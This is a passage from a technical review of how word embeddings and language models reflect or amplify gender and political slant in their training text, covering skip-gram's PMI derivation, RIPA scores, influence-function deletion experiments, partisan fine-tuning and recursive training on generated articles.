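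Suppose "illegal" occurs near "immigrants" 80 times in a corpus where chance predicts 10, and the program draws five random neighbours for each real one. It will then meet this pair about 80 times as a real example and 50 times as a random one. The loss is lowest when σ(*w*·*c*) equals the share of real examples, 80/130 or 0.62, and this happens when *w*·*c* is log(80/50), or 0.47. In general,

$$w\cdot c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

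where *k* is the number of random neighbours per real one. (The logarithms in this section are natural ones, so a pair that occurs eight times as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 2.08 instead of 3.) This is still the standard account of skip-gram. *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026), for example, restates it in a review of methods for embedding networks.

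The equation holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair of words separately, and real vectors are much too short. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With *k* at 5, the training objective ended up 36% away from its best possible value when each word had 500 numbers, and 7% away when each had 1,000. Training gives more weight to errors on frequent pairs, so the vectors reproduce common associations more faithfully than rare ones. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, which no product can match. Some mismatch between vectors and counts is therefore inevitable, and the test for amplification is whether it tends to strengthen associations.

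### From counts to an expected score

RIPA, their replacement for WEAT, is short for relational inner product association. Let *x* be the vector for "democrats" and *y* the vector for "republicans". The RIPA of any other word *w* is

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=\frac{w\cdot(x-y)}{|x-y|}$$

This is a projection on a political axis, with positive values on the Democratic side. Unlike a cosine, it isn't divided by the length of *w*, so the vectors and the counts can be put on the same scale. To find the value the counts imply, Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly. The calculation then has three steps.

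1. Multiply *w* by the context vectors of the two party names and subtract. The term log *k* cancels, which leaves

$$w\cdot x_c-w\cdot y_c=\text{PMI}(w,x)-\text{PMI}(w,y)=\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

Here *p*(*w*|*x*) is the share of *w* among all the words near "democrats".

2. RIPA uses word vectors, so the context vectors have to go. Assume that every context vector is the matching word vector multiplied by the same positive constant, λ. Then *w*·(*x* − *y*) is the log ratio divided by λ.

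3. Express the length of *x* − *y* in terms of counts as well. The formula for this comes from an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018):

$$\lambda|x-y|^2=-\text{csPMI}(x,y)+\alpha,\qquad \text{csPMI}(x,y)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)$$

The co-occurrence shifted PMI, or csPMI, is the logarithm of the product of *p*(*x*|*y*) and *p*(*y*|*x*), so it is closer to zero when the two names often appear together. The second constant, α, depends on how often words occur near themselves.

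Together, the steps give the score that the corpus implies:

$$\text{expected}(w)=\frac{1/\sqrt{\lambda}}{\sqrt{-\text{csPMI}(x,y)+\alpha}}\ \log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

Suppose "progressive" is four times as likely to occur near "democrats" as near "republicans", which gives a log ratio of 1.386. Suppose also that each party's name makes up about 1.1% of the words near the other, which gives a csPMI of −9. Ethayarajh and colleagues set λ to 1 and α to −1, so the square root is √8, or 2.83, and the expected score is 1.386/2.83, or 0.49. If "progressive" scores 0.49 in the trained vectors, the vectors reflect the corpus. A score of 0.90 would be amplification, because the expected score would be that high only if "progressive" were almost 13 times as likely to occur near "democrats" as near "republicans".

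The method suits skip-gram best. GloVe learns its own corrections for word frequency during training, and these make the expected score harder to interpret.

### What happened to gendered words

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and calculated both scores for each word, averaged over ten gender pairs such as "woman" and "man". They then averaged the absolute sizes of the scores within three groups of words:

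| Group | Words | Expected from the corpus | Measured in the vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "ballpark" | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |
| Stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |

The change for neutral words was not significant (*p* = 0.84), but the other two changes were (*p* < 0.001). Skip-gram therefore left most of the vocabulary about as gendered as it was in the text, but strengthened the gender association of words that already had a clear one.

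Individual words varied a great deal. In these examples, negative scores are female and positive ones male:

| Word | Expected from the corpus | Measured in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| king | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| hormonal | −0.326 | −0.551 |
| ballpark | 0.254 | 0.050 |

The association of "nurse" with women became more than five times as strong, while that of "doctor" shrank by more than half. "Architect" went from slightly female in the text to male in the vectors. Because Ethayarajh and colleagues compared absolute sizes, "architect" counts as a case of amplification, even though the vectors reversed its association in the text rather than strengthening it.

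The way the words were chosen may explain part of the difference between the groups. The stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues found by searching an embedding trained on Google News, so they are words that this embedding associates strongly with gender. If embeddings tend to make similar errors, the list will contain more exaggerated associations than weakened ones, even if both are equally common in the whole vocabulary.

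Word frequency may also matter. The neutral words all occur at least 10,000 times in the corpus, but Ethayarajh and colleagues give no such minimum for the other groups. Rarer words have noisier vectors, and noise raises an average of absolute values. If a word's true score is zero, measured scores of 0.2 and −0.2 each add 0.2 to the total.

### Words that share neighbours

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order co-occurrence. If the vectors reproduced the PMI table perfectly, the product for "nurse" and "she" would depend only on how often those two words occur together. Short vectors cannot store a separate value for each pair, so sharing neighbours with other words that occur near "she" also moves "nurse" towards the female side.

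*Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence* (Rekabsaz, West and colleagues, 2018) examined which neighbouring words contribute most to a word's association with gender. It converted skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia into much longer ones with a separate number for each neighbouring word. The largest contributions to the female side of "nurse" came from "midwife", "nurse", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina". On the male side, they came from words such as "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant". Most of these words name jobs or ranks, so much of the apparent association with gender is similarity to other occupations in which one gender predominates.

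Rekabsaz and colleagues then measured first-order associations alone. From the word and context vectors, they estimated how often each occupation occurs with words such as "she", and compared the result with the share of women in that occupation in the United States. For skip-gram, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.70, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for the usual measures based on the similarity between vectors. The researchers report the same advantage for every type of embedding, but in their results for GloVe with one of the two sets of employment figures, the usual measure did slightly better (0.60 against 0.56).

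The first-order measure showed more bias towards women for "nurse" and "housekeeper", even though leaving out shared neighbours should have reduced the bias if they exaggerate these associations. However, the two results are hard to compare because Rekabsaz and colleagues rescaled each measure by its own smallest and largest values. Employment figures are also a poor test of amplification. An embedding that moved a newspaper's stereotypes closer to the real labour market would correlate better with those figures but reproduce the newspaper less accurately.

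### How far the assumptions hold

The expected scores depend heavily on λ. If λ were 0.25 instead of 1, they would all double. The stereotyped words' association would then weaken slightly, from 0.506 in the corpus to 0.450 in the vectors, and the neutral words would lose more than half of theirs. The contrast between the groups would remain, because λ changes every expected score by the same factor. The contrast is therefore a more reliable finding than the claim that neutral words stay the same.

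Setting λ to 1 also implies that a word's two vectors point in the same direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues support this value by citing *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017), but Mimno and Thompson found that the context vectors point almost directly away from the word vectors. The resulting error may be limited if training shifts all the context vectors in one direction by the same amount, because the shift cancels when one party's vector is subtracted from the other's.

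Another kind of mismatch would not cancel out. Words seldom occur right next to themselves, so the product of a word's two vectors, its word vector and its context vector, should be low, but it would be high if they pointed in the same direction. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, argue that the context vector is the word vector with the signs of about half its numbers reversed. They derive this from their own idealised assumptions, such as that word vectors are random draws from a bell curve.

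To see what such a reversal would do, take vectors with only two numbers and reverse the second one in the context vectors. Let the difference between the word vectors of "democrats" and "republicans" be (0.9, 0.5), so that the difference between their context vectors is (0.9, −0.5):

| Word | Product with the word vectors | Product with the context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| "progressive" at (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.4 |
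| "moderate" at (1, −1) | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The right-hand column contains the log ratios that the counts imply. RIPA uses the products on the left, so it would show strong amplification for "progressive" and a strong weakening for "moderate", even though the vectors store the counts without error. *What the Vec?* (2018) makes the related point that products of two word vectors overestimate PMI compared with products of a word vector and a context vector. It also describes earlier findings that the first kind of product is higher for similar words, such as "mansion" and "cottage" for "house", while the second is higher for related words, such as "kitchen" and "estate".

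So the amplification of "nurse" might come from comparing two word vectors rather than from errors in training. People who use the vectors are affected either way, because most software discards the context vectors and most applications compare word vectors with each other. But a researcher who keeps the context vectors can tell which is the cause. The product *w*·(*x*<sub>c</sub> − *y*<sub>c</sub>) should equal the log ratio without λ or α, as in the first step of the derivation. If that product matches the counts and RIPA doesn't, training has preserved the association and the comparison of word vectors has changed it.

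The value of α is also hard to justify except as a fit to the data. In the theory, α is twice the logarithm of the chance that a word's neighbour is the same word. A value of −1 would put that chance at 61%. A more realistic 1% would make α about −9.2, and the formula would then require taking the square root of a negative number for the two party names in the example. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose −1 because it gave roughly the right distances between the words in their gender pairs, so researchers studying politics would have to estimate α again for party names. The relation between csPMI and distance is also loose. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had a magnitude of about 0.5, so one explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

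The choice of word pair is another source of doubt. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected RIPA to change little if "king" and "queen" replaced "man" and "woman". Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tried changing the word pair with ready-made vectors trained on Google News, and 91 of 320 professions switched between male and female. "Surgeon" was male on the axis from "she" to "he" but female on the axis from "woman" to "man". The choice of formula matters less, since RIPA and a cosine measure usually agreed on whether a word leaned male or female for a given word pair. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) found a correlation of 0.92 between scores from the two kinds of measure.

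Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the measured bias is an artefact of the measures. This problem is less serious when comparing vectors with counts, because changing the word pair affects both. If "surgeon" also occurs relatively more often near "woman" than near "she" in the text, the difference between the two axes reflects a difference in the text. Averaging over ten pairs, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did, also reduces the influence of any one pair.

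### Using the counts themselves

Researchers can avoid these assumptions by measuring a newspaper's slant with the log ratio. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, tested this measure on Wikipedia. They counted how often each occupation occurs near words for women and near words for men, and compared the log ratios with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.69, almost the same as for skip-gram and GloVe (both 0.71). It rose to 0.79 when they gave less weight to occupations with uncertain counts, an adjustment not available for vectors.

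A log ratio is easy to interpret. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male ones. It also has a simple margin of error. If a word occurs *a* times near one side and *b* times near the other, and both are small compared with the total number of neighbours, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}}$$

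This is useful in a test for amplification as well, because it shows how uncertain the expected score is. Suppose that "democrats" and "republicans" have the same total number of neighbours, and that "progressive" again occurs four times as often near "democrats":

| Times near "democrats" and "republicans" | Interval for the log ratio | Interval for the expected RIPA |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 0.90 to 1.88 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
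| 8 and 2 | −0.16 to 2.94 | −0.06 to 1.04 |

A score of 0.90 is outside the interval for the larger sample, so sampling error in the counts is unlikely to explain it. In the smaller sample, the same score would not be evidence of amplification. These intervals are probably too narrow for news, because the formula treats every occurrence as independent, while newspapers repeat the same phrases for weeks.

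The counts also depend on how one combines the words. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* found an average csPMI of about −11 among gender pairs and similar family words. With that value, the expected score of −0.190 for "nurse" corresponds to a ratio of 1.8, not 3.7, although both studies used Wikipedia. Valentini and colleagues pooled their word lists, so common words such as "she" and "her" dominate the result, whereas an average over ten pairs gives "gal" and "guy" as much weight as "she" and "he". The two studies may also have used different windows. A ratio of 3.7 would give "nurse" an expected score of about −0.41, and skip-gram would then have amplified the association 2.5 times instead of 5.5.

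One advantage of embeddings over counts is that they connect synonyms such as "crooked" and "corrupt" without a longer word list. They do this because synonyms tend to appear near the same words, but such shared neighbours may also exaggerate the association of "nurse" with women.

### What this suggests for political words

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect their method to apply to other associations but left those to future work. If political associations behave like gender associations, nicknames such as "gop" and "dems" should show the most amplification, since they share nearly all their neighbours with the party names. Words that one side favours, such as "woke" or "pro-life", should show somewhat less, and neutral words such as "weather" should show none on average. An embedding would then exaggerate the slant of the words that most interest political researchers, but not of most words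 in a newspaper.

One reason to expect a less regular pattern is that political writers spend much of their time describing their opponents, so the words near a party's name are often its critics' words. If a conservative paper regularly accuses Democrats of wasting taxpayers' money, "taxpayers" will occur more often near "democrats" than near "republicans". But if the paper writes about taxpayers in much the same way as it writes about conservatives and small businesses, the shared neighbours will move the word's vector towards the Republican side. The association in the vectors could then be weaker than in the counts, or even reversed, as happened with "architect". This wouldn't show whether the vectors or the counts better represent the paper's attitude.

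The political embeddings described so far would need extra work before they could be tested this way. The derivation is for skip-gram, but Rozado and al-Gharbi used continuous bag of words for their 47 outlets, and KhudaBukhsh and colleagues used FastText. Most political studies also report cosines, which discard the vector lengths needed for the comparison with counts. A new study could train skip-gram on one newspaper, keep the context vectors, and count neighbouring words with the same window and the same deletion of common words as in training. It should take its political words from an outside source, such as speeches in Congress. Choosing words by the position of their vectors would favour a finding of amplification, and choosing those with the most lopsided counts would favour the opposite finding.

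The comparison also needs to correct for unequal attention to the parties. Levy and Goldberg point out that word2vec draws its random neighbours in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75, rather than to frequency itself. In the derivation above, this adds a quarter of log(*p*(*x*)/*p*(*y*)) to the log ratio of every word. The added term is small for "man" and "woman", which are about equally common. But if a newspaper mentions the governing party ten times as often as the opposition, the term is 0.58, which adds about 0.20 to the expected RIPA at a csPMI of −9. Without the correction, a politically neutral word such as "weather" could appear to lean towards the government.

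## Experiments that change the training text

Two newspapers may differ in their topics, house style and amount of text as well as in their politics, and any of these could make their embeddings differ. To avoid this problem, a researcher can add or delete articles in a single corpus, train a new embedding with the same settings, and compare it with the old one. Training also varies at random, so the researcher repeats the runs to measure that variation. Any difference between the vectors beyond it must come from the change in the text.

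The most detailed experiment on changing the training text of word embeddings tested gender stereotypes, so it applies to politics only by analogy. Researchers have experimented with partisan text, but using language models rather than word embeddings.

### How much one document contributes

Brunet and colleagues define the differential bias of a document *p* as the bias of the embedding trained on the whole corpus minus the bias of one trained without *p*:

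$$\Delta_p B = B(w)-B(\tilde{w})$$

If an embedding has a WEAT score of 1.14 and would have scored 1.10 without a certain article, that article's differential bias is 0.04. A negative value means the article makes the embedding less biased.

Training a new embedding to test the removal of each article is impractical with an archive of more than a million, so Brunet and colleagues estimate the effect with influence functions, a statistical technique for predicting how a fitted model would change if some of its data changed. GloVe suits this approach because its table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of one table per document, so a document can be removed by subtracting its table. Working out how this changes the vectors is harder. For their larger embedding, a full influence calculation would need a square table with about 86 million rows.

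Their shortcut is to keep the context vectors and the corrections for word frequency at their trained values. Each word's vector then depends only on that word's own counts, and a table of 200 by 200 is enough to update it:

$$\tilde{w}_i\approx w_i-\frac{1}{V}H_i^{-1}\big[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i)-\nabla L(X_i)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the change in the pull on the word's vector when the document's counts are removed. *H* describes how firmly the remaining text holds the vector in place, and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary.

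Suppose, to simplify, that a word's vector is a single number, and that training sets it to the average of the logarithms of how often the word appears near each of ten neighbouring words. If "scandal" is one of the ten and a single article supplies half of the word's occurrences near it, deleting that article lowers the logarithm for "scandal" by 0.69 and the vector by 0.069. If the word had two neighbours instead of ten, the vector would fall by 0.35. Deleting an article that supplies 1 of 2,000 occurrences would barely change the vector in either case.

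### Predictions and retrained embeddings

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and on 1.41 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. One WEAT measured how much closer science words are to male words than arts words are. The other measured whether words for musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than words for weapons are, a bias that few people would object to.

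The effect of deleting a single article was too small to detect among the random differences between training runs. Brunet and colleagues therefore deleted whole sets of articles, choosing those with the highest or lowest predicted differential bias, and trained five new embeddings after each deletion. The predictions matched the results closely, with an *r*² between 0.986 and 0.997 across the four combinations of corpus and test. When a deletion reversed the bias, however, the predictions underestimated the size of the change.

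Of the 40 targeted deletions, 38 changed the bias significantly. Only 2 of 36 random deletions did, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level.

Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the *New York Times* embedding's gender bias, which was initially 1.14. Brunet and colleagues chose 10,000 articles for their effect on GloVe, but removing them also reduced the bias in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, so the articles' influence doesn't depend on one training algorithm.

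Most of the influential articles affected the bias as one would expect. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduced it, and obituaries of male astronomers increased it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science and arts words on the WEAT lists, so a search for articles in which the listed words occur together would have missed them. On Wikipedia, removing the ten articles selected by the influence method reduced the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten selected using PMI values.

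Another explanation for the large effects is that WEAT gives rare words as much weight as common ones. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists, and rarer words moved more when articles were removed (*r*² = 0.83). Removing 0.07% of the articles could reverse the score partly because a few articles can move a few rare words. The reversal therefore doesn't mean that those articles contained nearly all the gender bias in the newspaper, and someone could manipulate a WEAT score in the same way.

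### What the method could show about partisan articles

The same calculation should work for a newspaper's score on a political axis. Adding up the differential bias of articles by author, section or source would show whether a paper's slant comes mainly from its opinion columns, its political reporters or the agency reports it reprints. But the approximation holds only for small deletions, so if agency reports made up a third of the political coverage, a researcher would have to delete them and retrain the embedding to measure their effect.

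A high differential bias wouldn't prove that an article is slanted, because quoted insults and accurate reports of scandals also move the vectors. Rare nicknames would be a particular problem, since the few articles that use them would look very influential. Deleting an article removes its topic along with its framing. To isolate framing, one could leave every article in place and change only the phrase "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants".

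The method also doesn't distinguish reflection from amplification. It shows which articles produce an association, but it doesn't compare the association's strength in the vectors with its strength in the text.

### Two later uses of influence functions

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, extended the method to skip-gram and other neural networks. They used 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, each consisting of a sentence that expressed a point of view and an editor's more neutral version. They trained one embedding on the original sentences and another on the neutral ones, and measured the bias of both with four WEATs:

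| Test | Original sentences | Neutral versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and careers | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| Gender and mathematics | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Gender and the arts | −0.43 | −0.82 |
| Race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.55 |

This comes close to the experiment with "illegal" and "undocumented", because the wording changes while the subject stays the same. The neutral wording removed the association between gender and careers, but the other three scores moved further from zero. The editors were correcting opinionated language in general, not stereotypes. Some of the changes may also be noise, since the standard deviation between runs in Brunet and colleagues' Wikipedia embeddings was 0.15 for one test and 0.21 for the other.

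Silva and colleagues then looked for the sentences responsible for each score. Two of the most influential sentences for racial bias in the neutral text defined Jewish self-hatred and Islamophobia, and neither contains any of the test's names or pleasant words. African-American names were closer than European-American ones to religious terms (0.12 against 0.06), so sentences linking religion with hatred also moved the African-American names towards "unpleasant". Similarly, in a political embedding, an article about crime in a city could affect the score of the city's governing party even if it doesn't mention the party.

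Further training that reversed the effect of the bias-increasing sentences and reinforced the effect of the bias-reducing ones lowered the race score from 0.53 to 0.02. However, Silva and colleagues chose the sentences with the same test they used to measure success. They also used only artificial data when they compared their influence estimates with actual retraining, so the evidence for individual sentences is weaker than Brunet and colleagues' evidence for sets of articles.

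*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) reweights documents instead of deleting them, giving less weight to the counts from documents that increase bias and more to the counts from documents that reduce it. On the Simple English Wikipedia, this lowered the science and arts score from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments and weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964. A user would have to repeat the procedure for every association of interest.

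These reductions are much smaller than an unexplained difference between the two papers' starting scores. With the same number of articles and nearly the same settings, Brunet and colleagues started from scores of 0.957 and 0.108. The papers give different minimum word counts, 15 and 20, but the same vocabulary size. Both papers averaged ten runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Some detail of the text, training or scoring probably differs, and it evidently affects the result more than the reweighting does.

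### Training language models further on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of political text on two already trained models: RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Using the same settings each time, they further trained a separate copy of each model on each of six collections of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit forums in the same three groups. The centrist collections help to show the effect of further training itself, although the centrist Reddit forums weren't about politics.

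Feng and colleagues measured the result with the political compass test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. It scores social values from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and economic values from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement". GPT-2 wrote an answer, and another model classified the answer as agreeing or disagreeing.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right. The largest reported shift came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which changed RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller:

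| Average change in RoBERTa | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| After training on Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| After training on news | 0.64 | 0.90 |

(With one Reddit shift of 6 points, three collections can average 1.60 only if shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The average may also cover additional models.)

Feng and colleagues also split each collection into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier text. But training RoBERTa on more text and for more passes did not move it towards the ends of the scale.

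The experiment shows that partisan text can change a model's answers. Feng and colleagues describe the models as reinforcing the polarisation in their training data, but they didn't score the articles on the same scale as the models. A shift of 0.64 could therefore be smaller or larger than the slant of the news that caused it.

They next trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. These are some of the hate-speech scores, out of 100:

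| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The left-trained models were one or two points better at recognising hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-trained models were better for dominant groups such as men and white people, but the model trained on right-leaning Reddit forums was the worst of the four at recognising hatred of men. In the misinformation task, models tended to be stricter with false claims from media with the opposite political leaning. Overall accuracy changed little, except that training on right-leaning Reddit text lowered the misinformation score from 88.4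 to 85.1.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found a consistent effect from less text. They continued the training of Meta's Llama-2-13b on media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. After only 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with writing systems similar to Chinese. The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so it can't be compared with the shifts on the political compass.

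### Training a model on its own articles

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied the separate question of whether slant grows when models learn from machine-written text. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The resulting model, generation 0, wrote a new version of every article by continuing its title and each successive passage of the original. These versions became the training text for generation 1, and so on up to generation 10. A classifier labelled every article as left, centre or right.

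| Model | Articles labeled right-leaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before any training on the news articles | 46.8% |
| Generation 0, trained on the balanced articles | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |
| Generation 10, with 10% real articles in every round | 41.9% |
| Generation 10, with all earlier training text kept | 42.7% |

The share of centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning ones had almost disappeared by generation 6. In an example about Trump and immigration, "illegal immigrants" replaced "undocumented immigrant" from generation 0 on.

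Part of this growth may have occurred because the models always chose the most likely next word. A model that gives "illegal" a probability of 55% and "undocumented" 45% would write "illegal" every time, and the next model would then learn from text in which "undocumented" never occurs. The rule for choosing words adds the slant, as it does when a classifier turns 55% in the data into 100% in its output. Letting the models choose words in proportion to their probabilities would test this explanation.

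The classifier is another weakness. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on real articles, but by generation 10 the text was largely incoherent. The classifier has to give even incoherent text one of three labels, and if it tends to choose "right", the decline in quality would look like a growing slant. Adding real articles prevented both the decline and the growing slant, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

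Wang and colleagues argue that slant can grow even without a loss of quality. Their experimental evidence comes from a version of the test that used only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, although every round included real articles. But all of the original training text was centrist, so a perfect copy would have scored 100%, and the rise brought the model closer to its source rather than exaggerating it. The version published in December, *Bias Amplification* (2025), adds simulations in which bias grows without sampling error, which shows that this is possible in principle.

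A useful control would give the model the same number of training rounds on human-written text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes such a control in a test of gender bias, which measures whether a model recognises people's occupations equally well from biographies of men and women. The gap between men and women stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points over repeated rounds of human text, but reached between 14 and 20 points with machine-written text, depending on how the model produced it. Repeated training alone is therefore unlikely to have widened the gap, at least for gender.

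### Comparing training data with models' stances

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model from scratch. Some instead compare the opinions in a model's training data with the opinions in its answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* made this comparison for three families of open models and eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The main training text had 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The ratios were 6.3 and 4.5 in two collections used for later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

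The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. But the four text collections used for the main training also correlated with one another, at 0.96. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with its own data, they must correlate at 0.77 or more with any other collection that correlates with that data at 0.96. The result therefore can't show that a model's stances came from its own training text in particular. As with the newspaper scores, the correlation also doesn't show whether the models amplified the stances in their data.

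In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method and found lower correlations. They searched five text collections for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and had Llama-3-70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, correlated with their own training text at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the eight models tested did not match the opinions of Americans in a survey, but six, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI hasn't disclosed, correlated significantly with the same three collections. Llama-3-70B was also one of the eight models, so its opinions may have influenced both sides of the comparison.

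Comparing finished models from different countries raises similar problems. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a model's region affects its training data, its languages and the moderation of its answers, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences.

### What carries over to word embeddings

The small shifts that Feng and colleagues found are most relevant to embeddings that start from a pretrained model, such as those trained on Discord messages or Slovenian news, because in both cases the earlier training limits how far new text can move the result. An embedding trained from scratch on one newspaper doesn't have this limit, so it should reflect the newspaper more closely.

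Word embeddings also lack the later training that shapes a chatbot's answers. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) used nine language models to write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 real ones. Models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed clearly from those without this training. A chatbot's political answers are therefore poor evidence of what an embedding would learn from the same web text.

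The composition of that web text matters for both. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data for Uyghur. A static embedding trained on such data would learn much of its political vocabulary from state media.

Wang and colleagues' experiment would need an extra step to apply to embeddings, which don't produce text. One could train a separate embedding on the articles from each generation and measure whether "immigrants" moves closer to "illegal" from one generation to the next. Counting how often the two words appear together in those articles would show how much of the shift came from changes in the text.

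## Search engines and classifiers built on slanted embeddings

Slant in an embedding matters to most people only if it reaches something they use, such as a search engine or a chatbot that looks up articles before answering. Slant in these systems can also come from the examples chosen for training, the people who label them, the documents searched or the model that writes the answer, so a slanted result doesn't prove that the embedding caused it.

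### From word vectors to a sentiment classifier

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in word embeddings*, traced bias from word vectors into a classifier. They trained one GloVe embedding on the German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main parties, then aligned the two spaces. They measured bias about gender, nationality and sexual orientation, not political parties. The Wikipedia vectors showed stronger stereotypes, such as the link between women and nursing, while the social media vectors showed stronger prejudice, meaning more negative associations with one group than another.

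They then trained a classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word is positive or negative, and gave it first names typical of nine nationalities. Names are neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased classifier should score them near zero. This one tended to rate German names as positive and foreign names as negative. The classifier reproduced the vectors' difference between men and women unaltered, so it reflected that difference rather than amplifying it.

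A classifier can turn a modest difference between two vectors into opposite labels. In an invented example, a classifier doubles a vector's first number, adds the second, and subtracts 0.5. It labels the word positive if the result is above zero and negative if it is below. If "Lukas" is at (0.3, 0.2) and "Emre" is at (0.1, 0), they score 0.3 and −0.3, so "Lukas" is labeled positive and "Emre" negative.

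Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two corrections, one to the vectors of supposedly neutral words and one to the classifier. Both reduced the bias, but the second worked much better because the classifier had learned associations that remained in the corrected vectors. In the example, setting the first number of both names to zero would still leave "Lukas" 0.2 ahead because of the second number.

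Biased vectors can also be useful. When the researchers trained classifiers to find sexist comments on German parties' Facebook pages, the classifiers did better the more closely the bias in their embedding matched the bias in the comments.

### Annotators or text?

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, found party bias in their own classifier, which rates how positive a text is from 0 to 100. They built it on a Polish version of RoBERTa and trained it on social media posts, mostly political, that 20 annotators had rated. To test it, they entered the names of well-known politicians, alone and in sentences.

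The table gives the average lead of each opposition party over the coalition that governed Poland until late 2023, after adjusting for gender:

| Party | Names alone | Political sentences | Names alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| New Left (left) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

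Party and gender together explained 67% of the variation in the scores for names alone. The far-right opposition scored as well as the centre, so the bias looks more like hostility to the government than a preference for the left. The analysis covered only 22 politicians, so the figures for individual parties are imprecise.

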